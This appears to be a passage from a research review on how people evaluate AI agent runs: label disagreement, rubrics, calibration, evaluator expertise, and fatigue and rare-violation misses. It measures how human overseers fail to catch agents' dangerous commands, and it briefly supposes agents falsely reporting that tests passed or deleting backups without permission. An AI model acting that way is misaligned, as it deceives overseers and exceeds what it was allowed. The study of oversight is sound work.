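The participant who accepted five of the six recipes was wrong only if the guidelines required a complete list. When guidelines leave such a question open, evaluators have to decide for themselves, and their labels can differ even if they all read the run correctly.

### Three sources of disagreement

In the earlier example, a user asked for a table through resy.com and the agent booked it through opentable.com. If two evaluators disagree about whether the agent succeeded, the cause may be the user's instruction, the labelling rule or an evaluator's mistake.

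The instruction to use Resy is ambiguous because the user may have insisted on Resy or just named the first site that came to mind. Rosset and colleagues mention a similar problem with asking where NeurIPS 2025 is taking place, because users may differ on whether an answer can leave out the secondary venue in Mexico City.

Their guidelines allow the agent to use a different website unless the user has indicated otherwise, but do not specify whether naming a site counts as indicating otherwise. If they specified that it does not, an evaluator who still failed the run for using OpenTable would be misapplying a clear rule.

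| Source of disagreement | In the booking example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous instruction | The user may or may not insist on Resy | Ask the user, or adopt a rule for such requests |
| Gap in the labelling rule | Naming a site may or may not make it a requirement | Add the case to the guidelines and relabel similar runs |
| Misapplied rule | The guidelines call the site flexible, but an evaluator fails the run | Correct the label and retrain the evaluator |

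All three causes produce the same split vote, so a reviewer cannot tell them apart from the labels alone. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record which guideline they relied on for each label. If neither evaluator can cite a rule for the booking, the guidelines probably have a gap. If both cite the same rule but reach opposite verdicts, either someone misapplied the rule or its wording is unclear. In that case, the reviewer knows which rule to examine.

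Sometimes it is unclear whether the guidelines or the evaluator was at fault. Modgil (2026), in *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, asked three annotators to mark the points in a coding agent's run where it should have paused, reflected or clarified what it was unsure of. One annotator marked 53 of the 56 actions "clarify", apparently believing the task was to label each step's type. The instructions described intervention as the exception, which suggests that the annotator misapplied them. But "pause", "reflect" and "clarify" could also be read as step types.

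Modgil discarded these labels and gave the annotator a clearer brief, which stressed that flags should be rare. In the final labels nobody flagged more than 15 actions, but agreement on which actions to flag was still close to chance. The new brief corrected how often the annotator flagged actions but did not give the three people a shared idea of when to interrupt. The misreading was easy to notice because the count was so extreme, whereas an annotator who misunderstood the task and flagged ten actions would have looked normal.

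### Prescriptive and descriptive guidelines

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of guidelines. Prescriptive guidelines ask annotators to apply one stated view, so a disagreement means the guidelines or the labelling needs correcting. Descriptive guidelines ask for the annotators' own views, so a disagreement may reflect a real difference of opinion or carelessness, and researchers cannot easily tell which. The study by In and colleagues took the descriptive approach when it left its experts free to decide which strategy an agent should have followed.

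To compare the two, Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20. Each group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful.

| What the group received | Percent agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A question about their personal feeling | 73.9 | 0.20 |
| A question about the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5 | 0.15 |
| The same question, with detailed guidelines | 93.7 | 0.78 |

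Expected agreement was about 0.7 in all three groups, so a change in label balance does not explain the higher kappa. People given the short definition agreed with each other no more than people asked for their personal opinions, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts they disagreed on. People given only a definition probably fall back on their own views.

Evaluators of agents may disagree if they are told only to judge whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. Rosset and colleagues gave their contractors examples along with that question, but the contractors still disagreed on a fifth of the outcomes. Detailed guidelines may help less with agent runs than with short posts, because evaluators of long runs also disagree when one of them misses something.

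Guidelines cannot cover every case. Röttger and colleagues consider some gaps inevitable, and long guidelines require more training and take longer to consult. Facebook's moderators worked from a 300-page document.

### Rubrics

A rubric replaces one broad verdict with several narrower ones. For the restaurant booking, evaluators might judge separately whether the agent chose the right restaurant, time and party size, and whether it used Resy. Two evaluators who disagree about overall success could still agree that the agent met every criterion except using Resy.

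Whether the run passes then depends on how the rubric combines the criteria. If the agent must meet all of them, as in the desktop study by Hu and colleagues, the run fails. With a pass mark of 0.8, it passes if the Resy criterion carries at most a fifth of the points. Whoever writes the rubric makes this choice, which each evaluator would otherwise make alone.

Rubrics can also introduce errors. Rosset and colleagues used language models to write theirs and found that early versions often contained "phantom criteria", requirements that the task never stated. One user wanted a live music event on Eventbrite and songs by its artists on Spotify, but the rubric also included requirements for ticket information and links. Criteria could also overlap, so an agent that picked the wrong neighbourhood and then searched for hotels there could lose points twice for one mistake. To avoid this, the researchers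 now judge each criterion by what the agent knew at the time. They estimate that better rubrics accounted for roughly half of the improvement in their AI judge's kappa.

It is less clear that people label single criteria more consistently than whole runs. In *iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a simulated iPhone, four annotators graded 128 runs. They marked each of about eight criteria per task as passed or failed and gave an overall verdict. The numbers of runs graded by each annotator add up to 128, so no two people graded the same run, and the figures compare people only with an AI judge.

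| | Whole run | Single criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 128 | 1,094 |
| Percent agreement with the AI judge | 89 | 86 |
| Kappa with the AI judge | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Range of kappa across the four annotators | 0.64–0.92 | 0.67–0.72 |

Agreement was slightly lower on criteria than on whole runs. Jang and colleagues attribute the lower kappa for criteria to label balance, since 67% of the criteria were met, but this explains only a small part of the difference. Expected agreement was about 0.56 for criteria and 0.53 for whole runs. If it had been 0.53 for both, the kappa for criteria would have risen only to about 0.71.

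Jang and colleagues also take the narrower range of kappas across annotators as a sign that people judge criteria more consistently than whole runs. But each annotator graded only 26 to 47 runs, compared with 217 to 397 criteria, so the kappas for runs vary more by chance and could easily differ by 0.2 among four equally consistent annotators. Even identical kappas would not show that the annotators agreed with one another, because two people who each match the judge on 86% of the same criteria could match each other on anywhere from 72% to 100% of them.

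People and the AI judge agreed on all 27 criteria about taps and selections, but disagreed on about 15% of those that called for interpretation, such as whether the agent had summarised something correctly. So a rubric probably helps most when its author can turn a vague question into something evaluators can see on the screen. Even then, people and the judge can disagree, as they did on 11.5% of the 270 criteria about opening an app. In CUAVerifierBench, two people judged the same runs and agreed less on rubric scores than on the overall outcome.

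### Calibration rounds

In a calibration round, evaluators label some practice items separately, discuss where they differed and agree on how to read the guidelines. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement before and after such a discussion.

The study's two annotators judged explanations of language-model errors, not agents' actions. For each wrong token a model had produced, they decided whether a heat map of the input explained the error, only a graph of the model's internal layers did, or neither did. If they found an explanation, they also classified the pattern of failure, such as giving too little weight to a relevant word.

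| Judgement | Dataset | Agreement before | Agreement after |
|---|---|---|---|
| What explains the error? | IFEval (following instructions) | 71.4% of 21 | Not given |
| Same | MATH (mathematics) | 50.0% of 16 | Not given |
| Same | EvalPlus (coding) | 47.4% of 19 | 88.2% of 34 |
| Which pattern of failure? | IFEval | 38.9% of 18 | Not given |
| Same | MATH | 40.0% of 5 | Not given |
| Same | EvalPlus | 58.3% of 12 | 83.3% of 24 |

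Only EvalPlus has figures for both rounds, so its 88.2% agreement on explanations cannot be compared with the 71.4% on IFEval or the 50.0% on MATH. Agreement on explanations in EvalPlus rose from 9 of 19 cases to 30 of 34, which is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Agreement on failure patterns rose from 7 of 12 cases to 20 of 24, which could be due to chance alone.

The two EvalPlus rounds probably used different cases, because their case counts add up to 53, the number of usable cases in that dataset. If so, the annotators were not just repeating answers they had already discussed, but the later cases may have been easier. Practice may also have helped, and the study had no comparison group that practised without a discussion.

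Evidence from agent runs is weaker. In *LongRCA Bench*, students agreed on the exact faulty step in only 40.3% of pairs, even after a calibration round. Jang and colleagues later collected labels for 64 runs by two other agents, without the calibration they had used for the original 128 runs. Kappa with the AI judge was 0.49 for one agent and 0.60 for the other, compared with 0.77 before. They think the missing calibration explains part of the lower agreement, but the agents were different and each sample had only 32 runs.

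### Removing ambiguous items

Results can also look better when researchers leave out unresolved items. Shang and colleagues had human labels for 243 samples but used only 226 to measure how often a panel of five AI judges matched them, because the judges' votes on the other 17 were tied. Sixteen of these ties concerned how far an agent's reasoning recognised a risk, which was also the question on which people agreed least.

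The panel matched the human label on 173 of the 226 samples, or 76.5%. Counting the 17 ties as failures lowers this to 71.2%, and lowers the figure for risk recognition alone from 68.2% to 54.9%. It doesn't change the agreement between people, because Shang and colleagues calculated that from all 243 samples.

The exclusions in *LongRCA Bench* matter less. Zhang, Feng and colleagues removed 60 of 1,200 runs. Even if students would have disagreed on all 60, including such runs at the same rate would lower exact-step agreement only from 40.3% to about 38%. Adjudication hides much more disagreement. Every remaining run has a single reference step, so readers cannot tell whether two students found it independently or experts had to choose between their answers.

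Tan and colleagues filtered their cases far more heavily. They excluded 43% of the EvalPlus failures because they could not identify the token where the output went wrong, and another 37% because they found no suitable alternative token for comparison. So the 88.2% agreement applies to only about a fifth of the failures.

Removing ambiguous items makes sense when researchers want to test a judge on questions with known answers, but it is misleading when they want to predict performance on everyday runs, because users will keep giving ambiguous instructions. Researchers can avoid the problem by publishing scores with and without the removed items. They can also repair faulty items. Jang and colleagues carried out every candidate task by hand and corrected 44 of 175 tasks, some of which asked for flights that did not exist or had criteria that no agent could meet.

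### Shared readings and correct readings

The main objection to calibration is that evaluators can learn to share a wrong reading of the guidelines. If a team decides that OpenTable is an acceptable substitute for Resy, everyone will pass the booking run, even if most users who name Resy want that service specifically. The annotators working for Tan and colleagues may have learned to make the same mistakes as one another, since nobody checked their labels against an independent answer. Rosset and colleagues used practice runs with reference labels, which pass on the researchers' reading along with any errors in it.

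Arguably, a designer can legitimately decide how raters should interpret a vague guideline. Röttger and colleagues point to social media companies, which need labels that follow their content policies whatever the annotators personally believe. A company that builds a booking agent can decide that the agent must always use the site a user names. The correct label is then the one that follows this policy, so calibrating raters to it makes their labels more accurate as well as more consistent. Written guidelines also let other people see and challenge the choice, which matters because, as Röttger and colleagues warn, choosing a single view can exclude people who had no part in the decision.

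A designer can decide only what the agent should do, not whether a booking exists or whether users are happy with it. Rosset and colleagues assume that most users would accept another booking site, but this is a claim about users and could be false.

Researchers could use descriptive guidelines to survey people who book restaurants online about whether they would accept the OpenTable reservation, then write the answer into prescriptive guidelines for the evaluators. Three evaluators are too few for such a survey, but 100 respondents would give a margin of error of about ten percentage points. If the respondents split evenly, a rule to accept or reject the reservation would go against the wishes of about half the users, so the designer would do better to have the agent ask before it books elsewhere.

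## Expertise of the evaluator

Evaluators need to know the labelling rules, the field the agent works in, and how to read the agent's log. For example, guidelines can state that an agent's code must not break other parts of a program, but an evaluator who cannot follow the code will not notice when it does.

Suppose an agent reports that it fixed a bug in a calendar program and that all the tests passed. A programmer who knows calendar software may notice that the fix fails when the clocks change. An evaluator used to reading agent logs will look for the test output, since the agent's report could be false. An evaluator trained on the rating rules knows whether a working fix without documentation counts as a success.

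Knowing the field mainly keeps evaluators from accepting faulty work that looks right, though it can also keep them from rejecting a correct but unusual solution. Familiarity with logs helps them find evidence and trace an error to its source. Evaluators who don't know the rules can understand a run perfectly and still give it the wrong label. Someone with one kind of knowledge may lack the others. The computer-science students who worked on *LongRCA Bench* for Zhang and colleagues knew the field but still often disagreed about the exact faulty step.

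### The same work, different evaluators

Comparing separate datasets is a weak way to measure the effect of expertise, because their tasks and guidelines also differ. This is true of the dataset that researchers labelled for Lù and colleagues and the one that contractors labelled for Rosset and colleagues.

*Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares expert and non-expert ratings of the same 21 AI-generated plans for using public data on gene activity to predict which lung-cancer patients would respond to immunotherapy. Models working alone produced nine of the plans, and agents with a package of research procedures and analysis tools produced the other twelve. Two experts each rated every plan. Four biomedical reviewers without specialist knowledge of the topic divided the plans so that two of them rated each one. The table shows how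 much higher each group rated the plans made with the package, on a seven-point scale.

| Model | Change in experts' score | Change in non-experts' score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +1.25 | +0.23 |
| GLM-5.1 | +0.50 | −0.17 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | +0.25 | +0.13 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | +0.25 | +0.30 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.00 | +1.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.25 | −0.38 |

Of the six models, Kimi K2.6 improved by far the most according to non-experts, but not at all according to experts. Yao and colleagues suggest that the package made its plans more readable and better organised, while problems with the evidence remained. Across all six models, the improvements seen by non-experts and experts are almost uncorrelated (about −0.1).

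The evidence is weak because each row compares one or two plans made without the package to two made with it. The groups also answered different questions. The experts gave a single score for overall quality, while the non-experts' score is an average of five items, including clarity and usability. Nobody checked whether the proposed predictors were biologically valid, so the study cannot show which group was right.

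*Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (2026) gives a clearer example of the difference between knowing a field and knowing the labelling rules. Annotators judged whether a self-driving system's planned path added a danger absent from a human expert's path. Three annotators were researchers, but only one knew the labelling logic and the full list of threats. At first, the other two's labels were almost as inconsistent as the non-researchers'. The gap shrank substantially once they had more worked examples. The non-researchers did not receive the same training, so their lower consistency does not show they could not learn the task.

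Better knowledge of the rules would not have prevented every error in that project. Some annotators wrongly thought a road was one-way, and some missed a drift onto the double yellow lines because they had not used the magnifier carefully.

### What code reviewers see

In software, comparing expert review with automatic tests of the same work shows what expertise adds. In METR's *Research Update* of August 2025, an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large open-source projects and passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of them. METR staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's changes and judged that none could be accepted into the project as it stood. They estimated that repairs would take 42 minutes on average, or 26 minutes where the code had passed the tests. The original developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours to do the work.

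Four of the 15 changes had passed the tests, and one of these still got the core function wrong. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three lacked proper documentation, three had formatting or type errors, and two had other problems, such as code that would be hard to maintain. An automatic check could have caught the formatting errors, but judging whether documentation is adequate takes someone who knows what the project expects. But the reviewers were not the projects' maintainers, and METR describes the repair times as very rough.

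In a later study, METR (2026) asked four active maintainers of three projects to review 296 AI-written changes, most of which had passed the tests of the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. METR did not tell them whether a person or an AI had written each change. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. Some had poor style, while others broke other code or did not fix the reported problem. This result is better than the earlier study's none out of 15, but the tasks were also much smaller, with human solutions that changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in the earlier study.

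The figure of one half includes a correction for the maintainers' own inconsistency. METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided the agents' merge rates by 0.68, which turns a raw rate of 34% into 50%. This assumes that maintainers reject good AI changes as often as good human ones, and that they never accept bad ones. The correction is also imprecise because it rests on only 47 changes. The 95% confidence interval around 68% runs from about 55% to 81%, so the corrected rate could be anywhere from 42% to 62%.

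The agents also had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human developer usually would. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current agents may do better.

A knowledgeable reader can also recognize good work that fails a test. OpenAI notes that tests written for one change can be too strict for other solutions to the same problem. Maintainers in METR's small check of changes that had failed the tests found a valid solution for 1 of 27 issues.

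Maintainers' everyday decisions would make poorer reference labels than these reviews. Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, found that maintainers usually gave no reason when they closed an AI-written change or marked it as "slop". When they did, the reason could be as vague as "looks AI to me". Acceptance does not prove that a change is sound either. Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed 6,774 merged changes by coding agents and found that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those for human-written changes in the same projects. Reviewers might not have been able to see all of these faults during review.

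### Specialists checking claims in their own field

Even specialists can miss errors in subjects they know well. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in long research reports written by AI agents. Each had published a peer-reviewed paper in the area as first author, and chose the three reports they felt most confident about from six. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers. The researchers made most of these false by changing a real sentence, for example by reversing cause and effect or dropping a qualifier. The specialists knew their full pay depended on passing hidden tests, but judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly.

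This score looks even worse given that 120 of the 143 test claims were false. An evaluator who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. Only 23 claims were true, so at most 23 of the specialists' 56 errors were rejections of true claims. If each verdict was either "supported" or "unsupported", the specialists must have accepted at least 33 of the 120 false claims, or 28%.

The study included no non-specialists, so it does not show how much worse they would have done. Checking a single claim can take hours, and specialists may be tempted to skip the check because they know what papers in their field usually report. Accuracy rose to 90.9% when the specialists later reviewed verdicts and evidence from AI agents.

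### Crowd workers and trained evaluators

Before agents became common, researchers often asked whether language models could replace crowd workers, people paid to do small tasks online. He, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4*, had 415 screened workers sort 3,177 sentence segments from scientific abstracts into five categories, such as "background" and "finding". They collected 20 labels per segment with each of two interfaces and tried eight ways of combining them. The best crowd result was 81.5% accurate, compared with 83.6% for GPT-4. Combining the crowd's labels with GPT-4's gave up to 87.5% accuracy. The workers only had to read short texts, so these results are weak evidence of accuracy on agent runs.

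Later work compares models with experts instead. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (2025) left out crowd workers because they might not label specialised material well enough. The first AI agent tested by Huang and colleagues judged roughly 73% of the hidden test claims correctly, compared with 61% for specialists working alone.

Crowd workers can still come close to experts when everything they need is on the screen. For *VisJudge-Bench* (2025), they rated the quality of charts and dashboards on a five-point scale. Individual ratings differed from the expert score by 0.55 to 0.59 points on average, slightly less than they differed from the crowd's own average (0.64 to 0.70), which suggests that the experts applied a broadly similar standard. None of these studies compared crowd workers with trained evaluators on the same agent runs, where much of the evidence may be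 hard to find in a log.

### Why experts disagree

Experts who judge professional work often disagree about which result is better. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had people from 44 occupations compare unlabeled work by AI and by a professional on the same task. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. *AgenticFinBench* (2026) reports similar comparisons of answers to financial questions. For *SimuVerity* (2026), engineering experts scored simulation models built by agents. For *MKA* (2026), raters who knew the field checked professional tasks against pass-or-fail criteria.

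| Source | Judgement | Agreement between experts |
|---|---|---|
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Which piece of work is better, or a tie | 70.8%, with half credit if only one expert chose a tie |
| *AgenticFinBench* | Which answer is better, or a tie | 71% |
| *SimuVerity* | Does the model meet the requirements, from 1 to 5? | Same score for 21 of 30, within one point for 28 |
| Yao and colleagues | Overall quality, from 1 to 7 | Average difference of 0.67 points |
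| *MKA* | Does the work meet this criterion? | 99.8% |

The two figures of about 71% are not equivalent. If all three verdicts were equally common, chance agreement would be 56% in *GDPval*, which gives half credit for ties, and 33% in *AgenticFinBench*, which appears to count only identical verdicts. Corrected for chance, agreement would be about 0.34 in *GDPval* and 0.57 in *AgenticFinBench*.

Agreement also depends on how different the two pieces of work are. Patwardhan and colleagues found that experts agreed most about weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's. As agents improve, experts may therefore disagree more often even if they judge just as carefully. Similarly, the experts in the study by Yao and colleagues usually gave close scores, but the plans were so similar in quality that the experts hardly agreed on which were better.

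The near-perfect agreement in *MKA* is only weak evidence that narrow questions help, because the tasks were different. Someone also has to decide which criteria matter. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) describes a business case that graders marked with rubrics they had written themselves, giving scores from 0% to 100%.

Expertise helps most with faults that have a checkable answer but look fine to an outsider, such as a reversed cause and effect or a fix that breaks another function. It helps less when everyone can see the fault and evaluators have to judge how much it matters. The maintainers in METR's later study rated about 85% of the human-written changes as at least 80% of the way to being ready but accepted only 68%, so at least half of the changes they refused were ones they considered nearly finished. Asking another maintainer would add a vote on such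 a change but might not reveal anything new. The project has to decide how much tidiness or documentation it requires.

Experts can write such decisions into criteria for others to apply. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) reports a preliminary test of AI judges that looked for bad sources. A judge built with expert guidance agreed with the experts' consensus with a kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.30 and 0.03 for two judges that coding agents built from a minimal task description.

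Experts should test their criteria on people outside the field, who may not share their assumptions. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), one criterion for pictures of a guide cane for blind people called for "sections that are a white color". An annotator without the relevant expertise took this to mean at least two white sections, but the rubric's designer would have accepted one. Changing the wording to "at least one section" would remove the ambiguity.

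## Fatigue and rare violations

Evaluators who know the rules and the field can still miss violations because they are tired, because violations are rare, or because they are used to approving actions. These causes have different remedies, though people often call them all fatigue.

An evaluator may approve a run in which the agent deleted a backup without permission for any of three reasons. Their attention may have declined with time on task, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement, so that they miss in the third hour a deletion they would have caught in the first. They may have missed it because violations are rare, when they would have caught it at any hour if half the runs contained violations. This tendency to miss more targets when targets are rare is called the low-prevalence effect. Or they may have approved the run out of habit, hardly looking at it because the last sixty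 were all harmless. A break may help a tired evaluator, but violations will be just as rare afterward.

### Approving an agent's actions

Most direct evidence comes from coding agents that ask permission before running a command. A permission prompt is far shorter than a trajectory, and the person answering it usually wants to get on with their own work.

Users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A perfect reviewer would approve the same share if 97% of the prompts were harmless, so the figure does not show that users are careless. It does not show that they trust the agent either, because repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving, as *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns.

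To measure errors, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work in a test environment and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

This decline is the closest thing to a measurement of fatigue in people supervising agents, but it has several possible causes. By the fiftieth prompt, a tester is more tired, has approved more harmless commands and has learned that dangerous ones are rare. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the position of the dangerous command at random, so the testers who met it late may also have been the fastest clickers. It also does not report how often testers rejected harmless commands. If they did so 3% of the time, like ordinary users, the 5% rejection rate for dangerous commands late in a session would be barely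 better than random rejection. Anthropic published the study to support replacing most prompts with an automatic check.

People also approve many unsafe requests in short sessions where such requests are common. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, in sessions of about 20 minutes. Volunteers who saw an ordinary prompt approved 55% of the unsafe requests, while those who also saw the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps approved 32.5%. In one scenario, the agent asks to send a file to an approved auditor, and nothing in the ordinary prompt reveals that the file contains the raw invoice data the user wanted to keep private. Some of what looks like approval fatigue may therefore be a lack of information.

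Habits can also form over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 repeat reviewers through 11,429 reviews of code changes by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the earliest tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the latest tenth, while comments on the code fell by 22%. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over roughly the same period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

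Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, but they cannot rule out that the agents' code improved, which would also explain the drop in comments. Without reference labels for the changes, nobody can tell how many of the extra approvals were mistakes.

Experienced users may also supervise differently. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to intervening occasionally, though the data do not show whether they intervened at the right moments.

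There is less evidence about finished work. In the programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants caught more silent defects in the second round than in the first, even though their physiological arousal declined over the session. They caught 12 of 24 defects that came right after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Seeing a failure may make people more careful for only a short time, but all 11 of the later cases came from six people.

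No trajectory dataset appears to report accuracy by position in a session, or to include repeat labels of a run by the same person some days later without new information. Either would take little effort to collect. For now, the best evidence on long sessions comes from other kinds of work.

### Time on task

In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance dropped after half an hour. Many laboratory studies have since found similar declines, but *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) found only four earlier studies of people doing their real jobs. The table includes three of these and the 2024 study itself. The fourth, a brief wartime report on radar operators, describes a decline after 30 to 45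 minutes but doesn't give the number of participants.

| Work | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Radar, with simulated targets among live traffic | 16 operators | No decline |
| Airport baggage, 20 minutes or up to 60 | 22 screeners | No difference between the groups, but some decline when bags came quickly |
| Norwegian mammograms | 148 radiologists, 610,104 women | Over the first 100 cases, cancers found fell by 5% and false alarms by 19% |
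| English mammograms | 360 experts, over a million women | No significant change in cancers found over 200 cases; share of women recalled for tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2% |

The English and Norwegian estimates are close, although the results look contradictory. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues report an odds ratio of 0.998 for every five extra cases. Over 100 cases, that is 0.998²⁰, or about 4% lower odds of finding a cancer, with a 95% confidence interval from 11% lower to 2% higher. A small decline is therefore possible in both countries, and a large one is unlikely. In both, readers became faster and raised fewer false alarms. This suggests they demanded stronger evidence before recalling a woman, rather than losing the ability to see cancers.

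A mammogram stays on the screen until the reader moves on, and an evaluator of agents can likewise set the pace and look back, whereas the jump of Mackworth's clock hand is over in a moment. But half of the mammograms took 36 seconds or less to read, while a trajectory often takes 20 minutes, so an evaluator might read only six in a two-hour session and could tire in the middle of one. Mammogram readers also don't have to remember an instruction while they read dozens of later steps, so the small decline in their performance doesn't guarantee that evaluators' performance will decline as little.

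### Rare targets

The low-prevalence effect is much larger. When Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether the same happens to professionals. They added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal work over nine months, which kept cancers at about 1% of cases. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 cases in one sitting, knowing it was a study, and missed 12%. The false alarm rate was 20% in normal work and 27% in the single sitting, a difference that could be due to chance.

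That sitting lasted about three hours, so tiredness should have made it the worse of the two. Other differences between a clinic and an experiment could still matter. Evans and colleagues also cite laboratory work by David Gur and colleagues, in which prevalence did not change how well radiologists told diseased from healthy cases. Gur's group later found that prevalence did change the radiologists' confidence ratings, which fits a change in how much evidence they required.

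*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a review of 62 comparisons from 29 publications, supports this explanation. It found that when targets were rare, people required much stronger evidence to report one, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations, with no reliable change in their ability to tell targets from other items. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report larger effects and some null results may be unpublished.

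Feedback after every item made the shift larger, so an evaluator who labels agent runs without learning which labels were right may be less affected than people in these experiments. The effect can even reverse. Caruso and colleagues describe studies in which people who sorted items along a continuum without feedback began to count more borderline items as members of a category once clear members became rare. An evaluator looking for "excessive" use of permissions, a less definite target than a deleted backup, might similarly start to flag trivial cases as serious ones disappear.

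### Order and timing in text annotation

Labels can also depend on what an annotator has just read. An annotator who worked on *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reported that reading several highly subjective texts in a row led them to give the next texts lower subjectivity scores. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes earlier experiments in which changing the order of questions about hate speech and offensive language changed how often annotators chose each label. Question order could similarly affect evaluators who answer questions about both success and side effects on the same run.

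Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, followed three students who labelled the sentiment of 3,565 Setswana tweets. Their agreement (kappa) fell from 0.92 in the first main batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Two of the students also more often gave the same label several times in a row, which may mean they were labelling without thinking about each tweet. Labelling speed did not predict agreement.

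The strongest predictor of agreement was how far apart in time the three students labelled a tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. Scheduling may explain some of this, since the later batches fell near deadlines and exams. Students who labelled a tweet in the same minute may also have been sitting together and talking, although the software hid their labels from one another. The study shows that a team's labels can drift apart over weeks, but it doesn't show whether people label worse late in the day. Trajectories take far longer to label than tweets, so a project that labels them could easily run for months.

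### A queue of 1,000 trajectories

Suppose an evaluator reads 1,000 trajectories, ten of which contain a violation. If each takes 20 minutes to read, a violation comes up about once every 33 hours. The table uses the two miss rates from Evans and colleagues and the miss rate for dangerous commands in Anthropic's test. Every row except the last assumes the evaluator wrongly rejects 30 of the 990 acceptable trajectories.

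| Evaluator | Violations missed, of 10 | Acceptable runs rejected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses 12%, as when half the cases were cancers | 1.2 | 30 | 96.9% |
| Misses 30%, as when 1% were | 3.0 | 30 | 96.7% |
| Misses 86%, as with dangerous commands | 8.6 | 30 | 96.1% |
| Approves everything | 10 | 0 | 99.0% |

Between the first two rows, missed violations rise by a factor of 2.5 while accuracy falls by 0.2 percentage points. The evaluator who approves everything has the highest accuracy. Accuracy can rise as misses increase, because people who require stronger evidence before rejecting a run also reject fewer acceptable runs. With the mammogram study's false-alarm rates of 27% and 20%, accuracy would rise from about 73% to 80% while the evaluator missed more violations.

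These miss rates come from images and commands, so they indicate the rough size of the problem but don't predict the miss rate for agent actions. A single queue is also too small to measure that rate, because an evaluator who misses 30% of violations would still miss at most one in about 15% of such queues. To learn its miss rate, a project has to combine results from many queues or plant violations of its own.

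### Remedies

Some laboratory studies find that breaks help, but others find no benefit. In mammography, detection hardly fell, so breaks could do little to improve it. They also have a drawback there, because they raise the recall rate. Readers recalled about 5% of women for further tests at the start of a working day and 3.5% by the 200th case, but even a 20-minute break pushed the rate partway back up. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend letting readers choose their own breaks, which also seems sensible for people rating agent trajectories.

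Shorter queues would help if misses build up over a session. Anthropic's test suggests that misses do build up with permission prompts, but even early in a session, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. Shortening a queue also doesn't change the share of violations in it. In a trial with over a million women, the second reader went through the mammograms in reverse order so that the two readers would tire on different cases, but this did not help.

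Planting test cases makes violations less rare for evaluators. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students look for a rare letter and added extra displays that always contained it, with feedback after each. In an eye-tracking experiment with 32 students, detection in the ordinary displays rose from 68% to 76%. But in an experiment with two target letters, students who saw only one of them in the planted displays got no better at finding the other. If the same holds for trajectories, planted file deletions would not help evaluators notice an unauthorised administrator account.

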